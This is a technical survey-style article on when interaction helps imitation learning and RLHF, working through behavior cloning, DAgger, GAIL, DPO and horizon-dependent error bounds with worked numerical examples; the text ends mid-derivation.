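# When interaction beats learning from recorded demonstrations: expert queries, rewards and on-policy data in imitation learning and RLHF

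## What counts as interaction, and what it is compared with

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from examples of an expert at work rather than from hand-written rules. The expert may be a person, another program or a larger model. Engineers use imitation learning to train cars to steer and robot arms to grasp, and it is the first stage of turning a language model into a chatbot. Researchers call it offline learning when the program learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The program can also interact, by asking the expert new questions, acting in its environment or getting feedback on what it has just produced. Interaction takes time and money and can damage a robot, so it matters what it adds to the recordings.

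Recordings of human driving contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Human drivers mostly keep near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain almost no images of the road from half a meter too far right, or steering commands to go with them. Yet a network that has made one small error ends up in that position. With human recordings alone, Bojarski and colleagues wrote, the car "will slowly drift off the road". They created the missing examples by shifting and rotating the recorded images, and paired each one with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

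The problem did not go away with better networks. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot, trained one driving program only on recordings and two others on situations they had driven themselves into in a simulator. The recordings-only program settled into a sensible lane position in 5 of 24 simulated tests, while each of the other two did so in all 24. Yet the recordings-only program was the best of the three at predicting human trajectories on recordings it had not seen before.

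*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Southeast University in Nanjing, is a newer example of the same pattern. The team adapted openpilot using human driving logs, and it left the road or its route in 56 of 433 simulated scenes. A second version, which also received corrections from a map-reading program for positions the car had reached on its own, did so in about 16. The team had tuned its method on those same scenes, and the second version also got other extra training, but ablations (reruns with one ingredient removed) indicate that the improvement came from the corrections.

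### States, policies and the gap to the expert

The theory describes all of this with a handful of symbols. An episode lasts H steps, and H is the horizon. At step h the learner is in a state s_h, say the current camera view, and takes an action a_h, say a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state with some probability P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h), which the learner can influence only through its action. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and one episode produced by running a policy is a rollout. If each step earns a reward r_h, the return of the policy is its average total reward:

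J(π) = E_π( r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H )

Write π_E for the expert's policy and π̂ for the learner's. The quantity that theorists try to bound is the gap

J(π_E) − J(π̂).

The rewards in this gap are used only to evaluate the imitator, which never sees them. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the expert π_E to be any policy, even a poor one, so a gap of zero means that the imitator does as well as the expert, and a negative gap means that it does better. They also fix the scale by assuming that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and some number R, which can be as large as H when every step can earn up to one point. Without such a convention, the loss might grow with the horizon only because longer tasks offer more total reward.

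The curb problem arises because E_π averages over rollouts of the policy π. The probability of a rollout is the probability of its first state, multiplied by π(a_h | s_h) and the transition probability at every step, so changing the policy changes which states are typical. The recordings contain states that the expert's policy reaches, but J(π̂) depends on the states that the learner's policy reaches. If an early mistake leads the learner into states absent from the recordings, it can make more mistakes there. Researchers call the resulting growth in loss compounding error.

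### Behavior cloning, and the same thing under another name

The simplest offline method, behavior cloning, ignores this difference. It treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Given n recorded expert trajectories, it picks the policy that minimizes the log loss

Σ_i Σ_h log( 1 / π(a_{i,h} | s_{i,h}) ),

where i runs over trajectories and h over steps. A policy that gave 90% probability to what the expert did pays about 0.1 for that step; one that gave it 1% pays about 4.6. The method needs no reward function, no knowledge of how the environment works and no further contact with the expert. Most proofs about it add an assumption called realizability, namely that the class of policies the learner can represent includes the expert's policy.

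Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual first step in making a chatbot, is behavior cloning applied to text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Fine-tuning on a well-written answer y to a prompt x then minimizes Σ_t log( 1 / π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) ), which is the formula above in different notation. Developers treat the prompt's tokens as part of the state, not as actions to copy, and leave them out of the loss so that the model learns to predict responses and not users' questions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

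*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found a similar drift in coding agents. It compared two agents with the larger model whose recorded work they had learned to copy, and the agents' histories moved further from the larger model's as an episode went on.

There is one real difference between text and traffic. In Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the transition rule for text is deterministic and known: the next state is the old text with one more token on the end. A language model can therefore produce as many rollouts as its owner will pay to compute, without touching the outside world. This stops being true once the model runs code or searches the web, because the next state then includes whatever comes back. (Many researchers also treat a whole response as a single action, which makes the horizon 1.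 That is bookkeeping, but it can hide the horizon from view.)

### Four things called "online"

Researchers call a training method "online" or "interactive" for at least four reasons, so two people who agree that online training helps can mean different things by "online".

In an expert query, the learner asks what the expert would do in a state that the learner chose or reached. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, make the most generous assumption, that the learner may ask at any time about any state. The survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguishes interactions by who starts them: algorithms that request labels, robots that call for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky, and humans who take the controls when they see trouble coming. The expert need not be human. In Kakade and Sun's off-road racing example, the expert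 was a planning program with expensive sensors and plenty of computing power, while the learner had only cheap cameras.

Environment access means that the learner can act and observe what happens, without anyone labeling anything. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy against it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that this second step requires interaction with the environment. Through interaction, the learner can discover that a certain steering angle ends at the curb, but it still needs the demonstrations to determine whether that outcome is bad.

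Fresh feedback is rewards or human judgments on outputs that the current learner has just produced and that no earlier dataset had scored. For example, annotators might compare two new answers, or a test suite might run a newly written program.

The remaining case looks almost identical in code, but a reward model trained beforehand on old judgments scores the learner's new outputs, so the scores are calculated from data the developers already had. Swamy and colleagues appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. Training a reward model on preferences can lose information, and sampling from the policy adds none. This does not prove the method useless, since long calculations are often worth doing. The argument also assumes that the reward model contains no information from outside the same dataset,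 so it would not apply to a scorer built on a stronger model or on extra data.

| What "online" refers to | What it supplies | New information about the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert queries | The expert's action in a state the learner chose or reached | Yes |
| Environment access | The state that follows the learner's action | No, only about how the environment responds |
| Fresh feedback | A new reward or judgment on an output just produced | Yes |
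| On-policy samples scored by a fixed reward model | A score computed from earlier judgments | No |

Real systems do not always fit in one row. The comma.ai training looks like expert queries, because the policy drives in a simulator and a teacher labels every state. But that teacher, built by Goff and colleagues, was a model trained on recorded human driving. It used where the human's car had gone next to determine how to return to the lane, so no human answered new queries. In terms of information about the goal, this method belongs nearer the bottom row than the top one, though it also uses a good deal of engineered knowledge about how cars respond to steering. The Nanjing group's teacher is closer to a true expert, because it used map data that the driving policy did not have.

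Strictly, on-policy data are states or responses that come from the learner's current policy. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

### Preferences, reward models and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines several of these ingredients. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard pipeline in three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning on good answers. In the second, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each of many prompts, human labelers choose the one they prefer, and a reward model r is trained on these comparisons to score responses. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which many later recipes followed, used roughly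 10,000 examples in the first phase, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 prompts in the third.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Let y⁺ be the response that the labeler preferred and y⁻ the other one. The model sets the probability of that choice at σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three means 95%. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. The reward model minimizes the log loss of the labelers' actual choices, averaged over all pairs:

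L_R = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The reinforcement learning phase then looks for the policy that maximizes

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π_ref is the fine-tuned model from the first phase. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref, as the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the new policy's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the divergence is large when the policy produces text that π_ref would hardly ever produce. Behavior cloning in effect minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the expert's outputs and is large when the learner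 gives little probability to something the expert does.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same target without the reward model or the sampling. The starting point is that the penalized objective has a known solution: the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). Solve this for the reward, and r(x, y) equals β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, again averaged over pairs:

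L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

This is L_R with the policy's log-ratio in place of the score. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implicit scores rank in the wrong order.

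DPO is the natural offline counterpart of RLHF because both can start from the same preference pairs, and both assume the same model of choice and the same penalty. If developers collect preferences only once, RLHF adds on-policy samples scored by a fixed reward model, but no new human feedback. Developers add new feedback when they ask labelers to judge the improved model's responses. Online DPO, which generates new pairs from the current model during training, also adds new feedback if a person picks the winner of each pair, but not if a fixed reward model does.

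### What to count

A claim that one method is more efficient than another needs a unit of measurement. Researchers use at least four: whole expert trajectories, single labeled states, rollouts and human judgments. The choice of unit can change which method looks more efficient.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure recorded demonstrations and interactive queries in the same unit of expert labor. One recorded state with the expert's action counts as 1 unit, so a full trajectory of H steps counts as H. One answer to an interactive query counts as C units. They take C to be at least 1, since they expect labeling a learner's rollout to require more labor than an ordinary demonstration of the same length. If H is 1,000, ten recorded trajectories take 10,000 units. If C is 4, the same labor yields 2,500 answers, each about a state the learner chose. The value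 of C depends on the application. For example, a driver may take much longer to judge still images one by one than to demonstrate by driving.

Rollouts use other resources. On a physical robot they take time, energy and equipment, and often a person to put everything back in place after a failure. In a simulator they take computing time. Collection and training for the Nanjing driving model took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor. For a language model that only writes text, a rollout takes only the computing time needed to generate the text.

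Human judgments are often easier to get than demonstrations, because saying which of two summaries is better takes less skill than writing a good one. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration gives an action for every step of the episode. Judgments are also expensive to collect at scale, and Lambert puts the cost of a serious effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. He describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over six weeks, so a model that keeps training will have changed by the time the judgments on its responses arrive.

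## Compounding errors and two interactive remedies

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the loss that compounding errors can cause. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, and later researchers have mostly tried to remove this quadratic dependence or to show that it need not arise.

### Where the square comes from

The argument starts from a policy that copies the expert well but not perfectly. In the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the H steps. Engineers can estimate ε from recordings held out from training. The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1 point.

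The remaining premise is pessimistic. Until its first mistake, the learner has acted as the expert would, so it is still in the kinds of states the expert visits, and ε still applies. After that mistake, it may enter states the expert never visits. Nobody has measured its error rate there, so the premise is that it could lose every remaining point.

Let ε_h be the error rate at step h. The first mistake falls on step h with probability at most ε_h, and it costs at most H points. Adding up over the steps gives

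J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ H · (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_H) = εH².

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each of them. If a mistake costs only its own step, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. If the first mistake forfeits its own step and all later ones, the learner loses step h whenever it has erred at or before h, which has probability 1 − 0.99^h. The expected loss is then

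Σ_{h=1}^{100} (1 − 0.99^h) ≈ 37 points.

Both learners have the same error rate on held-out recordings, so an engineer cannot tell from that rate alone which situation to expect. The bound gives 100 here, which is uninformative because a learner cannot lose more than 100 points. The quadratic growth is easier to see when mistakes are rarer. With ε = 0.001, the forfeiting learner loses about 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

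Even in a simple task, a learner can lose almost everything after one mistake. *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), describes a game in which the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 at every step and presses one of two buttons. The first correct press is the digit in the picture. After that, the correct press is the same as the previous correct press if the picture shows 0, and the opposite if it shows 1. The expert never errs, so a rule that uses the player's own last press fits every recording. A learner that follows this rule but makes one mistake is wrong at every later step until a second mistake corrects it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a problem of this type, which gives about 29 for 100 steps and an error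 rate of 0.01.

There is a gap in the argument, though. It takes ε as given, and shows that some policy with that error rate loses on the order of εH². It does not show that a sensible algorithm with plenty of recordings would ever end up with such a policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, went back to Ross and Bagnell's own example of quadratic loss and found that behavior cloning solves it perfectly after a single expert trajectory. (A newer objection, that behavior cloning trained with the log loss can avoid the square altogether, has the next section to itself.)

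### DAgger: asking about the learner's own states

When the learner ends up in unlabeled states, one remedy is to have the expert label them. An early version, forward training, used a separate policy for each time step. The policy for step 2 learned from the expert's answers in the states that the policy for step 1 led to, and so on. This works in theory, but a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and the learner can't run the full task until the last one is trained.

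Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains a single policy in repeated rounds:

1. Roll out the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
3. Add these state–action pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the policy on the whole collection.

The learner is still untrained in the first round, so the expert demonstrates. In later rounds the learner acts, and the expert only indicates what they would do. A human expert therefore has to show how they would steer while the car follows the learner's steering. Engineers can reduce this mismatch by letting the expert's action take effect some fraction of the time, provided that the fraction shrinks toward zero over the rounds. At the end they keep the policy that does best in validation.

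It is not obvious that this process ever settles down. New labels change the policy, the changed policy visits different states, and those states need labels in turn. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by treating training as a game from the theory of online learning. In round i the learner commits to a policy π̂_i, and only afterwards finds out what the loss function for the round is:

ℓ_i(π) = how often π disagrees with the expert in the states that π̂_i visits.

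In practice, the learner minimizes a smoother loss that is never smaller than this one. The learner's regret is its average loss over N rounds, minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over the same rounds. An algorithm has no regret if this difference goes to zero as N grows, even when an adversary picks the losses. One such algorithm, Follow-the-Leader, always plays the policy with the smallest total loss so far, which is what retraining on the aggregated dataset does. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, Kakade and Sun give its average regret as on the order of log(N)/N.

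Write ε_N for the average loss of the best policy in hindsight and γ_N for the regret. Then

(1/N) · ( ℓ_1(π̂_1) + … + ℓ_N(π̂_N) ) = ε_N + γ_N.

Each term on the left is a policy's error rate in the states that policy itself visits, which behavior cloning does not measure. The N error rates cannot all exceed their average, so at least one policy has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N in the states it visits.

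The result covers some policy in the sequence, or one picked at random, but not necessarily the last. Even with unlimited rollouts in every round, it needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon before the regret becomes negligible. It also relies on convexity, which holds for the linear models that Ross and colleagues trained but not for neural network weights. ε_N is small only if some policy in the class can agree with the expert in all the unusual states the learners reached.

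### Recoverability: what one mistake costs

An error rate is not yet a loss in points. To convert one into the other, let Q_h(s, a) be the expected reward from step h to the end if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of hybrid drivers. The learner drives for the first k steps and the expert drives the rest, for k = 0, 1, …, H. With k = 0 this is the expert, with k = H it is the learner, and neighboring hybrids differ in just one action. The gap between expert and learner is therefore the sum of the small gaps between neighbors:

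J(π_E) − J(π̂) = Σ_h E_{s_h ∼ π̂}[ Q_h(s_h, π_E(s_h)) − Q_h(s_h, π̂(s_h)) ].

This identity is called the performance difference lemma. The states in it are the ones that the learner reaches. Wherever the learner agrees with the expert, the term is zero. Wherever it disagrees, the term is the price of one wrong action followed by an expert rescue. A task is μ-recoverable if that price is never more than μ:

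Q_h(s, π_E(s)) − Q_h(s, a) ≤ μ for every state, action and step.

If the learner errs at rate ε′ in its own states, the H terms add up to at most μHε′.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01 again, the learner loses at most 5 points on average if the expert can recover from any single mistake by losing 5 points. If a single mistake sends the car over a cliff, μ is about 100, the bound is 100, and the queries bring no benefit. *On the Value of Interaction in Imitation Learning* (Xu, 2022) compares the two guarantees: each mistake in the expert's states can lose H points under behavior cloning, while each mistake in the learner's states can lose μ points under DAgger.

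μ depends on the environment, the reward and the expert. Ross and colleagues point out that it stays small if, a few steps after a mistake, the expert is back in the kind of states it would have been in anyway. Demonstrations may not show whether the expert can recover like this, since an expert who never skids never demonstrates getting out of a skid. If the learner loses one point for each disagreement with the expert's actions and nothing else, μ is at most 1 in any environment. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) later had the learner use the costs as well as the expert's choice of action, which matters most for learners that cannot copy the expert exactly.

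### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human steered around a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The learner was a linear function of the colors in an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. With behavior cloning, more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. SMILe, an earlier interactive method that randomly mixes the policies from all rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

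In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. The stages were randomly generated and about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Behavior cloning did poorly because the learner got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings contained no examples of Mario standing right up against an obstacle. With DAgger, this situation came up in the learner's own rollouts and was labeled by the expert, and the learner reached an average distance of about 3,000 units.

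In the third test, a model read handwritten words letter by letter, using its prediction for the previous letter as an extra clue. It got 83.6% of characters right when it was always given the correct previous letter in training, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. A wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input, so DAgger had less error to correct.

These results fit the theory but are now mainly of historical interest. All the learners were linear, and a linear function of a tiny image probably cannot reproduce a human's steering, however many laps it is trained on. The experiments therefore do not show whether behavior cloning failed because the demonstrations were missing states or because the model was too simple to copy the expert.

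### Practicing without an expert on call

Few experts will answer questions for hours. The other remedy requires only demonstrations from the expert. The learner then acts in the environment until its rollouts as a whole resemble the expert's.

Inverse reinforcement learning does this by way of a cost function. Many cost functions are consistent with the same demonstrations (if everything costs the same, every policy is optimal), so a common version looks for the cost c that most favors the expert over its strongest competitor, and gives the competitor credit for acting randomly:

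max_c [ min_π ( E_π[c] − entropy(π) ) − E_{π_E}[c] ].

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) say that compounding error is not an issue for inverse reinforcement learning, because the cost function ranks whole trajectories rather than single decisions. The drawback is the inner minimization, which requires solving another reinforcement learning problem every time the cost function changes.

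Ho and Ermon then proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) records how often a policy π visits state s and takes action a there, with less weight on later visits. A policy's expected cost is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · c(s, a) over all pairs, so two policies with equal occupancy measures have equal expected costs for any cost function c. Without regularization of the cost, the learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's exactly. An exact match is a bad idea with real data, because most state–action pairs never appear in a finite set of recordings, and the learner could then never visit them.

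Their method, known as GAIL, matches the occupancy measures approximately with the help of a classifier. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the classifier's objective as

max_D E_{π_E}[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ],

where D(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that should be high for the expert's pairs and low for the learner's. Training alternates between the two sides. The learner produces rollouts, the classifier learns to tell them from the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning step changes the policy so that the classifier finds the next rollouts harder to tell apart. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), this amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions, between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's, with a bonus for randomness.

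When the car is at the curb, the classifier gives every step a low score because the demonstrations contain no curbs. The learner can raise its total by turning back sooner or by not drifting in the first place. Unlike in DAgger, no expert tells it how to steer, so it has to discover by trial and error which steering angles work.

### Three ways to measure a mismatch

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2021) fits behavior cloning, DAgger and GAIL into one framework based on matching moments. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behavior, such as average speed or average distance from the lane's center. In each method, the learner plays against an adversary that searches for the function whose average differs most between learner and expert. If the averages match for every function in a class that contains the true reward, the learner must perform as well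 as the expert, even though it never observed the reward.

| Family | What the adversary compares | What the learner needs | Worst-case loss at mismatch ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Long-run value of the learner's and expert's actions, in the expert's states | Recordings only | εH² |
| DAgger | Long-run value of the same actions if the expert takes over, in the learner's states | Environment and expert queries | εμH |
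| GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning | Rewards along the learner's and the expert's whole rollouts | Recordings and environment | εH |

ε does not mean the same thing in every row, so the last column does not show that GAIL is the clear winner, even though GAIL needs no queries and its bound has no μ and no square. Consider a learner that steps off a cliff at the start of one episode in ten and otherwise behaves perfectly for 100 steps. If each step is worth one point, it loses 10 points per episode on average. An adversary who watches rollouts finds the learner at the bottom of the cliff in a tenth of all steps, so the mismatch per step is about 0.1, and 0.1 × 100 = 10. An adversary who checks only the expert's states finds a one-in-ten chance of a bad choice at one step in 100, so the mismatch per step is about 0.001, and 0.001 × 100² = 10. The policy and its loss are the same in both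 cases, but rollouts show the mistake at its full size during training, which gives the learner an incentive to remove it.

Swamy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cliffs. When mistakes are irreversible, a learner can keep its loss linear in H only if its error rate in the critical states falls in proportion to 1/H, whichever method it uses. This can be very hard to achieve in practice.

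The paper's experiments on simulated robots modestly support the value of practice. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the paper's own reward-matching method reached a strong policy with far fewer demonstrations than behavior cloning needed, but behavior cloning also reached the best performance once it had enough demonstrations. In a toy task with a drone in a forest, the expert sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right, and a learner that tried to match the average action flew straight into the trunk. A loss that rewarded swerving in either direction helped, but DAgger did not, because it still averaged the expert's corrections.

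### The price of exploration

Practice can require a lot of search, as Swamy and colleagues illustrate with a tree. At each of H steps, the learner chooses one of A branches. Every branch leads to a new place, and the expert always takes the rightmost one. Choosing a branch at each node along the expert's path means comparing A options H times, while searching for the best complete path means comparing A^H paths. With 3 branches and 20 steps, that is 60 options against about 3.5 billion paths.

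*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that even if the reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, a standard algorithm still has to try the other paths to learn that they are bad. That exploration is wasteful because the demonstrations already show where the good states are.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts some practice episodes by resetting the learner to a state from the middle of a demonstration, so that it has only a short way left to explore. In the worst case, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs a number of interactions exponential in H, while the version with resets needs only a polynomial number in each iteration. The resets can bring back the quadratic loss, because the learner is again practicing in the expert's states instead of its own, so the paper's practical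 algorithm mixes both kinds of start. Resetting is easy in a simulator or a text generator, but it is much harder to return a physical robot to the exact state it was in halfway through a task.

### How much data each remedy needs

All the bounds so far take some error ε as given, but someone planning a project has a number of demonstrations, N, and wants to know what loss to expect. Rajaraman and colleagues answered this in 2020 for the tabular setting, in which there are S states and the learner can infer nothing about one from another. The expert may also act differently at each step, and each step is worth up to 1 point.

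For behavior cloning with a deterministic expert, the calculation is short. The learner copies the expert perfectly in any state that appears in the recordings at that step, so it errs only in the ones that are missing. A state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from all N trajectories with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected error, which is never more than 1/N. With S states, the error rate is at most about S/N. Putting this into Ross and Bagnell's bound gives a loss on the order of

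SH²/N.

Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during N episodes of its own. In their hard example, a learner that takes the expert's action earns a point and moves to a random state. Any other action sends it to a bad state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Many of the other states are so rare that a good share of them never appear in N episodes. Exploring doesn't help, because ignoring the expert's answer leads to the bad state, where there is nothing useful to ask. The learner gets the most information by following the expert at every step, which produces the same data as N recorded demonstrations.

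Knowing the environment does help. In the same paper, the learner gets N demonstrations from a deterministic expert and the exact transition probabilities, as it might from a perfect simulator. The algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in every state found in one half of the recordings. For the remaining states, it calculates how often each candidate policy would visit them and picks the policy whose frequencies best match those in the other half. Its loss is on the order of the smaller of SH^{3/2}/N and H√(S/N), which beats the quadratic rate without querying the expert. However, practice doesn't give a learner exact knowledge of the dynamics, and Rajaraman and colleagues left open how much a finite number of practice episodes would help.

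Queries did not help in the 2020 setting because not even the expert can get out of the pit, so μ = H. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), Rajaraman, Han and colleagues kept the tabular setting with a deterministic expert and assumed μ-recoverability. A learner that can query the expert in N episodes achieves a loss on the order of μSH/N, up to logarithmic factors, and no such learner can do better once N is at least SH.

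The same assumption does not help learners that have only recordings. For any μ of at least 1, their worst-case loss is still on the order of SH²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this by adding a ladder to the pit, a single action that leads back to the ledges. The expert would use the ladder but never falls in, so the recordings do not show it. A learner that can query the expert finds out about the ladder the first time it falls. Without queries it has to guess, and because the theorem requires at least as many actions as steps, guessing probably takes up the rest of the episode. With only a few actions, a learner that tried them at random would soon get out, and this example would no longer force such a large loss.

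We can compare the rates using an example with 100 states, 100 steps, at least 100 actions, 100,000 episodes and μ = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What the learner has | Recoverable? | Worst-case rate | Points lost out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | No | SH²/N | 10 |
| Expert queries | No | SH²/N | 10 |
| Recordings and exact dynamics | No | SH^{3/2}/N | 1 |
| Recordings | Yes | SH²/N | 10 |
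| Expert queries | Yes | μSH/N | 0.5 |

In the recoverable case, the learner with queries needs H/μ = 20 times fewer episodes to reach the same loss. If one answer takes as much labor as four recorded actions, in Li and Zhang's units, the labor saving falls to a factor of 5, and with μ = 25 there would be no saving.

All of this depends on the tabular setting, where the learner has to work out the right action separately for every state at every step. Few real learners work this way. A neural network that drives a car uses the same weights at every step, so each demonstration gives it H examples of a single rule. Rajaraman and colleagues analyzed a simple case in the same 2021 paper, in which the expert picks the action with the highest score and the score is a linear function of d known features. If the expert may use different weights at each step, behavior cloning loses on the order of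 dH²/N, up to logarithms. If the weights stay the same, a classifier trained offline on whole trajectories reduces this to dH/N, because N trajectories bring the chance of any mistake in an episode down to about d/N, and an episode with a mistake loses at most H. Achieving this rate, which is linear in H, doesn't require queries, practice or recoverability.

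## When behavior cloning is already as good as possible

The proofs that behavior cloning can lose reward in proportion to the square of the horizon either take the learner's error rate as given or let the expert follow a different rule at every step. Foster and colleagues found that this quadratic growth disappears when the learner minimizes the log loss and can use the same rule at every step.

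Their main theorem concerns a deterministic expert. The learner chooses from a finite class Π of policies that includes the expert's, and picks the one with the smallest log loss on n recorded trajectories. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon H does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 0.014 points, whether an episode has 50 steps or 5,000. Longer episodes matter only if they offer more total reward or need a larger class of policies. If every step can earn a point, then R = H and the loss grows in proportion to H. Researchers had thought that achieving this linear growth for general policy classes required expert queries.

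The bound is more useful for showing how the loss grows than for predicting its size. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent so many policies that log|Π| is about 11 million. The bound then guarantees nothing with fewer than some 90 million recordings, although real networks learn from far fewer.

### Counting spoiled episodes

The proof uses whole episodes rather than single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. This could be defined in two ways: the learner drives while the expert, in the passenger seat, notes what they would have done, or the expert drives while a program notes what the learner would have done. Recordings provide information only about the second case, but the learner's performance depends on the first.

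The two probabilities are equal. In an episode without any disagreement, every action is both the learner's and the expert's, so the episode is equally likely whoever drives. In symbols, its probability is

P(s_1) · Π_h [ π̂(π_E(s_h) | s_h) · P(s_{h+1} | s_h, π_E(s_h)) ],

where Π_h here means a product over the steps. Adding this up over all such episodes gives the same probability of complete agreement in both cases, and so the same ρ.

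The number of disagreements can still differ enormously. A car that has left the road may disagree with the expert at every remaining step, while the expert's own recordings would show a single disagreement. So errors do compound. But an episode can't lose more than R, and the proof already charges all of R for the first disagreement, so the later ones add nothing:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ R · ρ.

The remaining step is to show that recordings make ρ small. This is easiest to see if all the policies in the class are deterministic and the learner picks any one that reproduces every recorded action. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction ρ of episodes matches all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them matches every recording is at most |Π| · e^(−ρn). This falls below δ once ρ exceeds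 log(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million policies and 10,000 recordings, the policies that match every recording probably all agree with the expert from start to finish in at least 99.8% of episodes.

The log loss extends this to policies that choose partly at random. Summed over an episode, it equals the logarithm of 1 over the probability of the whole trajectory, apart from transition probabilities that are the same for every policy. Minimizing it therefore selects the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely, a standard statistical method called maximum likelihood. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories τ,

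D² = Σ_τ ( √P_π̂(τ) − √P_{π_E}(τ) )²,

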